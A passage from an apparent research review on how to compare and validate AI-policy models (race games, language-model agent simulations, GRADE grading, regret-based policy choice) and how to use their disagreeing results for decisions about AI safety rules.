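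Publishing regulators' records makes users more trusting when GPT-4o plays the game and less trusting when Mistral Large does. Someone who averaged the two results might conclude that publication has little effect, even though the direction of the effect depends on the language model.

When users know the record, each language model's result matches the game theory prediction at one enforcement cost but not at the other. The match may be a coincidence, because a tenfold rise in enforcement costs turns success into failure in the theory but doesn't change the main outcome for either language model. Testing at only one cost would have made one of the language models look accurate.

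The results also changed when the agents played ten rounds. With GPT-4o, developers and regulators cooperated at first but less over time, which brought the overall results closer to the theory's predictions for a single round. With Mistral Large, cooperation fell at first and then recovered.

In another test, the team gave one agent at a time a personality, such as a strict regulator or a user who likes taking risks. They used a case with known records and cheap enforcement, where the theory predicts cooperation. With personalities, both language models mostly produced distrust and corner-cutting. Their results were closer to each other than without personalities, but GPT-4o's were further from the theory's prediction. The team suggests specifying personalities to make results more repeatable, but repeatable results may still be wrong.

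The models in the comparison use the same payoffs, but their agents reach decisions differently. In the evolutionary model, populations of 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators copy their more successful peers over a long period. In a single-round game, each language-model agent chooses once and can't learn from the outcome. This difference may explain some of the disagreement. The researchers hypothesize that text about real regulators influenced the language models. There are no data on real users, developers and regulators in this game to show which results are closer to reality.

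Newer studies have also found that the choice of language model affects the results. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents in two economic games tended to cooperate instead of reaching a Nash equilibrium, and the results depended on the prompt and the exact model. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats differences between model providers as an established finding for cooperation games.

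### A protocol for one AI policy scenario

A first AI policy comparison should test a rule that several existing models can represent with few changes. One candidate is a three-month halt for any developer that an auditor catches skipping required safety work. In the race game, careless developers are already punished by being slowed down, and language-model agents could follow the rule as written. The labs in Gan's model choose only how fast to go, so the model would need an added choice about safety work.

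The numbers below are illustrative. The teams would have to settle them before running their models:

| Input | Setting |
|---|---|
| Developers | Three of equal size, with no new entrants |
| Horizon | Five years, with results for each year |
| Baseline | An audit of each developer every three months, with no penalty |
| Policy | The same audits, but a developer caught skipping safety work must stop capability research for three months |
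| Detection | Each audit has a 60 percent chance of catching a developer that has skipped safety work |
| Speed advantage | Skipping safety work makes research 50 percent faster |
| Computing capacity | Doubles every nine months |
| Danger | The five-year risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if all developers do the safety work, and either 25 or 75 percent if none do |

Two levels of danger, each with and without the penalty, make four scenarios. The teams would keep their own assumptions about how much developers value winning, how they learn and how they respond to rivals, because the comparison is meant to reveal those differences.

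The scenario must specify how inputs change over time as well as their averages. In one COVID-19 round, the hub fixed the average duration and minimum level of immunity but not the exact way immunity declined. Howerton and colleagues found that some models were very sensitive to that detail, which contributed to large disagreements between teams.

The main outcome would be u, the share of capability research that developers do without the required safety work. Teams would also report how long the penalty delays the leading developer. The coordinators could then convert u into a risk of catastrophe with one agreed formula:

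P = 1 − e^(−H), where H = H_safe + u × (H_unsafe − H_safe)

H_safe is the total hazard if all developers do the safety work, and H_unsafe is the total hazard if none do. A 5 percent risk with the safety work gives an H_safe of 0.051, and a 75 percent risk without it gives an H_unsafe of 1.386. If the penalty lowers u from 80 to 30 percent, the risk falls from 67 to 36 percent, an effect of 31 points. If the risk without safety work is 25 percent instead, the same change in u lowers the risk from 21 to 11 percent, an effect of 10 points. Every team uses the same formula, so the formula can't explain why their models disagree about u. But the resulting risks are only as reliable as the assumed values of H_safe and H_unsafe.

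Before the main runs, every team would run a simple test case in which skipping safety work saves neither time nor money. The simulated developers should then almost never skip it. If they often skip it in one team's model, that team may have misunderstood the scenario or made a programming error. The teams would also record their hypotheses and submit their results before seeing anyone else's.

Each submission should include:

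- the distribution of the policy effect at each level of danger, with the same random draws for the baseline and policy runs so that chance differences do not blur the effect
- a spread that reflects uncertainty about the inputs, not the number of runs
- every parameter value and its source, including equations or estimates taken from another participating model
- the code, the results of individual runs and any changes the team made to fit the scenario
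- for language-model agents, the exact model versions, prompts, personalities and number of rounds, with results from at least two language models
- a blank, with an explanation, for any scenario the model can't represent

Some models could not estimate every outcome in the scenario. For example, *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who decide how often to monitor an AI system and developers who decide whether to make it safe, but its regulators do not adapt. Its model might be able to include the audits as a fixed rule, but it couldn't show whether auditors become careless.

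The coordinators would publish each model's distribution separately before mixing any. Versions of the same model would share one weight, much as some climate researchers reduce the weight of related models. Much of the software already exists. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes standard tools for collecting, combining and evaluating projections from many teams, which an AI group could adapt.

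The protocol should also state what would make the scenario no longer apply, such as a fourth developer catching up or a government introducing a different penalty. If a government adopted the three-month halt, researchers could compare the projections with actual behaviour until the scenario stopped applying. The teams could then rerun their models with the events that occurred, as Howerton and colleagues suggest for COVID-19, to find out how much of the error came from the scenario and how much from the models.

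## How can model results guide policy without a pooled number?

A policymaker may have to choose between AI rules before anyone runs a model comparison like the one just outlined. Existing models can still help, even if nobody can average their results. The policymaker can rate how much to trust each result, test the assumptions behind it, or look for a policy that works reasonably well whichever model is right.

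### Grading the evidence from a model

Health agencies often rely on models, for example to project a treatment's effects decades ahead. Over 100 organisations grade evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which usually rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. *GRADE Guidelines 30*, by Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues, explains how to apply GRADE to model results.

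An analyst first describes an ideal model for the decision, including the population, the policy, the outcomes and how they are related. The analyst then has three options:

- build a new model for the question, which is usually best if there is enough time, skill and knowledge of the subject
- use or adapt the existing model that comes closest to the ideal
- use several existing models, if nobody knows enough to tell which is the most relevant

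The third option seems right for AI policy, since nobody knows enough about a future AI race to pick the best model. But few AI policies have several independent models of their effects. For a common limit on development speed, an analyst would probably have to start with Gan's racing model and grade it.

Five problems can lower the grade. A result may be systematically too high or too low (risk of bias), or the model may fit the decision poorly (indirectness). Results or inputs may conflict without explanation (inconsistency), the estimate may be vague (imprecision), and similar models may have gone unpublished (publication bias). Three features can raise the grade: a large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and remaining biases that would have pushed the result the other way. Brozek and colleagues had not found a real example of the last feature in a modelling study.

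A model's inputs can be rated no higher than the weakest input to which the result is sensitive. Good data on the growth of computing power therefore can't make up for a guess about how dangerous AI is.

### A grade for the racing model

Suppose a government wants to know how much a binding limit on research compute would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe. Gan's main result is a reduction of 69 percentage points. The judgements in the last column are illustrative:

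| Criterion | Evidence | Effect on certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The inputs are judgements, assumptions or values fitted to them | Lowers it a lot |
| Indirectness | Every lab obeys the rule, there are no foreign labs, and danger ends with the takeoff period | Lowers it |
| Inconsistency | Published estimates of the danger differ widely | Lowers it |
| Imprecision | The effect ranges from 21 to 82 points when assumptions change | Lowers it |
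| Publication bias | Nobody knows how many similar models went unpublished | Unclear |
| Large effect | The size depends on a risk that Gan chose as an input | Does not raise it |
| Dose-response | Stricter limits lower the risk more, but this follows from the equations | Does not raise it |
| Opposing biases | The omitted factors could push the result either way | Does not raise it |

The estimates are inconsistent partly because they are defined differently. Besides the AI Futures Project's 75 percent, Gan cites a 2025 estimate by Greenblatt, also 75 percent, for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. In 2022, the group Samotsvety Forecasting put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25 percent. That estimate includes futures without a full-speed takeoff, so it should be lower, but nobody knows by how much.

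The table shows imprecision as a range, found by changing one assumption at a time. The effect is 60 points if racing labs put 25 percent of their compute into research instead of 50. It falls to 43 points if the commercial prize makes up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half. If safety research is a quarter less productive, racing becomes so dangerous that the effect rises to 82 points. The effect is lowest, at 21 points, under the lower full-speed risk of 25 percent. The range is not a confidence interval, because it leaves out combinations of changes and doesn't show how likely each one is.

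The 69-point figure would therefore get a grade of very low. But an analyst using GRADE rates each output separately, and the direction of the effect is less sensitive to the inputs. The common rule lowers risk in all of these variations.

The direction depends on safety research. A slower lab spends more months operating dangerous systems, so slowing down reduces risk only if growing safety knowledge outweighs that extra exposure. If safety research achieved nothing, delay in Gan's model would only add risk, and a common rule would not slow the labs. Evidence that today's safety research makes later, stronger systems safer would therefore support the direction more than a better estimate of the full-speed risk would.

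Grading has limits. Brozek and colleagues write that specific methods for combining judgements of bias and indirectness across several models still need to be developed. Most AI policy models would probably also get a very low grade for their estimates of effect size, so the grades alone would rarely help a government choose between policies. The reasons for a grade are more useful because they show which evidence is missing.

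### Testing a race model on people

Researchers can test some behavioural assumptions on people. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment. They paired the players, who acted as companies racing to develop a technology.

In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front then won 100 units of money, compared with at most 2.4 for a single round. But a player who won or tied could lose everything:

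chance of losing everything = maximum risk × share of rounds played unsafe

The maximum risk in the experiment was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In a short version of the 2019 race game with the same speed advantage, developers switch to safe play at a disaster probability of about 78 percent. The experiment had somewhat different payoffs, so its threshold could differ too. Still, a model of this kind would predict safer play at 90 percent than at 60.

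The researchers had registered that prediction in advance, but the data did not support it. Average behaviour in the two groups differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations. Players' willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, didn't predict unsafe play either.

The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and it differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the difference. According to one figure caption, unsafe play was more common at the higher risks, but the signs of the test statistics and regression estimates indicate that it was less common.

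The clearest pattern, which came from unplanned analyses, was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. The main regression implies that a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by 1.8 if the player had just played safe, and by 2.7 if the player had just played unsafe. A 50 percent chance would rise to about 65 percent in the first case and 73 percent in the second. Some of this may be because certain pairs took more risks throughout. In a regression that allows for differences between pairs, the multipliers fall to 1.3 and 1.8, and the 1.3 narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

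The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, an effect that was only just significant. After a round in which both had been unsafe, players who were behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose unsafe development.

The experiment is most relevant to how models represent reactions to rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that earlier race models often leave out developers who start unsafe and then copy their rival. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole race, so it can't react when a rival pulls ahead. If real developers copied each other, both carelessness and caution could spread from one lab through the industry.

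The researchers then built an evolutionary game model that includes copying. It roughly reproduces the differences between the groups, but this is not an independent test of the model because they chose its strategies and settings after seeing the data. The best fit also required a lot of random behaviour.

Game players can't show how an AI company would behave. They played for about nine rounds and risked only their own winnings, so nobody outside the game could be harmed. A company has investors, employees, regulators and a reputation to consider, and it may calculate more carefully than someone playing online. The game's rules also made unsafe work faster, so the experiment is no evidence that skipping safety work speeds up real AI development.

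### How often modellers check their models

Checking one assumption is easier than checking a whole model. Von Hoene, Von Hoene and colleagues (2025), in *All Models Are Wrong, But Can They Be Useful?*, reviewed 536 studies that used agent-based models of COVID-19. About two-thirds of the studies claimed to be useful for policy or to other researchers. The reviewers recorded whether each study described four kinds of check:

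| Check | All studies (percent) | Studies claiming usefulness (percent) | Other studies (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, that the program does what its designers intended | 13 | 15 | 10 |
| Calibration | 49 | 53 | 42 |
| Sensitivity analysis, of how results change with the inputs | 39 | 42 | 34 |
| Validation, that the model matches reality well enough for its purpose | 35 | 41 | 24 |

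Only 12 of the 536 studies, about 2 percent, described a systematic framework that included all four. The share of studies describing validation rose from 22 percent in 2020 to 43 percent in 2023. But studies that claimed to be useful were less likely than the others to share their code (39 versus 45 percent).

These figures cover the checks that modellers reported, so they may understate how much checking was done, especially verification, which modellers may do without mentioning it. They also don't measure the quality of the checks. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 74 percent of their entries on average before someone else settled the differences.

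An unchecked assumption in a model can lead to harmful policy. Von Hoene and colleagues cite a model of the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak in Britain that assumed the disease could spread between neighbouring farms. The model projected a much larger outbreak than occurred, and the authorities killed millions of animals in response.

COVID-19 modellers could compare their results with regular counts of cases and deaths. AI policy modellers have no such record for catastrophes or for most unsafe work inside companies, so they will find validation harder even if they attempt it more often.

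### What can be checked without the other policies

More data would not remove every obstacle to validation. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, consider simulations in which language models play people. They argue that the usual tests of predictive accuracy don't work for forecasts from these simulations, because nobody can observe what would have happened under policies a government did not choose.

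The same is true of a single patient in a drug trial, who either takes the drug or doesn't. Medical researchers get around this by randomly assigning many patients to each group and comparing the averages. A national AI law usually applies to every developer at once, and there are only a few leading developers, so researchers can rarely run a similar trial of the whole law.

Researchers can still check parts of a model:

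- Another team can rerun the program and look for errors.
- Measurements can replace some assumed inputs, such as the growth of computing capacity.
- Once a government has adopted a policy, researchers can compare the projection for that policy with events.
- Researchers can look for the behaviour that produces the model's result. In Gan's model, for example, labs respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.
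- A regulator could audit a random selection of projects more often and compare how developers handle them.

A policymaker would have good reason to give less weight to a model that failed several of these checks, although none of them would confirm a 69-point fall in the probability of catastrophe.

Luo and colleagues argue that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, especially if they have an interest in the result. They also warn that an imperfect result can gain authority once officials put it on record, and that later modellers may then calibrate their models to it. Gan's repeated use of the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75 percent risk shows that something similar can happen in research.

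### Choosing a policy when models disagree

Robust decision making is a method for choosing a policy when people can't agree on which model is right or how likely each is to be right. Analysts test candidate policies under many combinations of models and assumptions. They look for the conditions under which each policy fails and revise the policies to reduce those failures. They want a policy that does acceptably well across many possible futures, even if another would do better in the future that seems most likely.

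Supporters have proposed using this approach for AI governance. In one outline, researchers would build an agent-based model of developers, regulators and users, search for policies that balance several goals, and then test those policies across a wide range of futures. The outline includes only rough sketches of such models.

Regret is one way to compare the policies. A policy's regret in a model is the benefit of the best available policy in that model minus the benefit of the policy itself. In this invented example, the benefits are reductions in some risk, in percentage points, with regrets in brackets:

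| Policy | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean benefit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 40 (0) | 0 (20) | 10 (5) | 16.7 | 20 |
| Licence | 25 (15) | 20 (0) | 5 (10) | 16.7 | 15 |
| Audit | 15 (25) | 15 (5) | 15 (0) | 15 | 25 |

The threshold and the licence have the same mean benefit, so averaging can't separate them. A policymaker who wants to minimise the largest regret, meaning the shortfall from the best policy, would choose the licence. Whichever model is right, that shortfall is at most 15 points for the licence, 20 for the threshold and 25 for the audit.

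This rule has an advantage over averaging when models are related. If researchers published ten versions of model B with the same results, the licence's mean benefit would rise to 19.2 points and the threshold's would fall to 4.2, but the regrets would not change.

However, the choice depends on which models the analyst includes. The rule selects the licence only if models A and B are both included. It would select the audit without model A and the threshold without model B. Someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by finding a reason to reject one model. The rule also doesn't weight models by probability, so a far-fetched model can determine the outcome as easily as a well-supported one.

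As a safeguard, analysts can set the criteria for including models before seeing their results. Brozek and colleagues recommend this for deciding which models are too indirect to use. Analysts could also publish which policy comes out best under each plausible set of models. If it is the same policy in nearly every set, disagreements about which models to include matter less.

Comparing regrets between models also requires a common unit, which most AI policy models lack. An analyst could instead set a minimum in each model's own units and count the models in which each policy meets it. If the minimum in the example is 10 points in every model, the audit meets it in all three, while the threshold and the licence each meet it in two. The audit would then be the best choice, although it has the largest regret. A policymaker therefore has to decide whether it is worse to miss a large benefit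 or to fall below the minimum.

Most policies also have several goals. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used a computer search to find good combinations of actions against harms from AI in the media. For political manipulation there were 31 possible actions, or about two billion combinations. The search scored each one with a formula of the form

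score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

The search selected only a few cheap and popular actions when the three weights were equal, but many more actions when harm reduction had the most weight. A language model estimated the harm reduction by rating short stories before and after it rewrote them to include the policies. The team had adjusted those ratings to match the judgements of members of the public, so they measure perceived harm, not actual harm. The team offers the combinations as a starting point for deliberation, which is appropriate because they depend so much on the weights.

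### Comparing directions and conditions

When analysts compare the direction of models' results, they should also report the conditions each policy needs to work, because a count of favourable results would leave them out.

Both the race game and Gan's model imply that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In Gan's model, the reason depends on how labs add to the danger. If each new lab brings its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five labs. Gan also cites a separate model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed.

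The models also help explain when restraint fails:

| Policy | When it fails | When it can work |
|---|---|---|
| One developer slows down | In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly; in the race game, an unsafe rival wins the prize | Every developer follows the same rule |
| Voluntary pledge | In Gan's model, each lab gains by breaking it | In the race game, those who break it face a strong enough penalty |
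| Safety standard | In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's model, a weak standard covers only the specialist company | A stronger standard covers both companies |
| Licensed private auditors | In Bova and colleagues' model, auditors earn money only by catching offenders | Auditors lose money if they miss offenders |
| Pause between two countries | In *Agreements Have a Clock*, growing compute leaves too little time to detect cheating | Monitoring is cheap and fast enough |

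In Gan's model, a single lab's restraint achieves a fairly constant share of the risk reduction that a common rule would. If one of the three labs limits research to 10 percent of its compute, the risk falls from 75 to 68 percent. If all three do, it falls to 52 percent, so the single lab achieves about 30 percent of the reduction. The share is similar with a limit of 5 percent.

How rivals respond when one lab slows down slightly depends on the value of winning. With N labs, the rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each lab's other business, and they speed up if it is worth less. That threshold is 3 times for three labs and 8 times for four. Gan's main case has three labs and a prize worth exactly 3 times each lab's other business, so rivals don't respond to a very small slowdown by one lab. An analyst who looked only at that case would miss the possibility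 that restraint makes rivals speed up.

Some models appear to disagree because they measure different outcomes. The race game counts only developers' earnings, and in it regulation can be a mistake when risk is low. In Gan's model, a common rule makes a catastrophe less likely even in the lower-risk case. A single rule could both reduce developers' earnings and make a catastrophe less likely.

Agreement among models is convincing only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose that, before any modeling, a policy is equally likely to help or harm, and that each model gets the direction right 70 percent of the time. If three independent models all predict that the policy helps, the odds that it does are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93 percent. If the three are versions of one model that are always right or wrong together, the probability is 70 percent, the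 same as with a single model.

Brozek and colleagues warn against this kind of double counting, such as when several studies use one model with different inputs. They suggest keeping only the version whose inputs best fit the question. Under that approach, an analyst would not count the racing model, *Agreements Have a Clock*, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* as three separate pieces of evidence for slower development, or count each race-game paper on sanctions, pledges or private auditors as new evidence for regulation.

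The experiment with human players is only partly independent of the race game. The players' choices are new evidence, but Han worked on both projects, and both assume that unsafe development is faster. Gan's model and the race game use different equations, but in both, finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning a valuable prize. If being first mattered little in the AI industry, both models would exaggerate the pressure to race.
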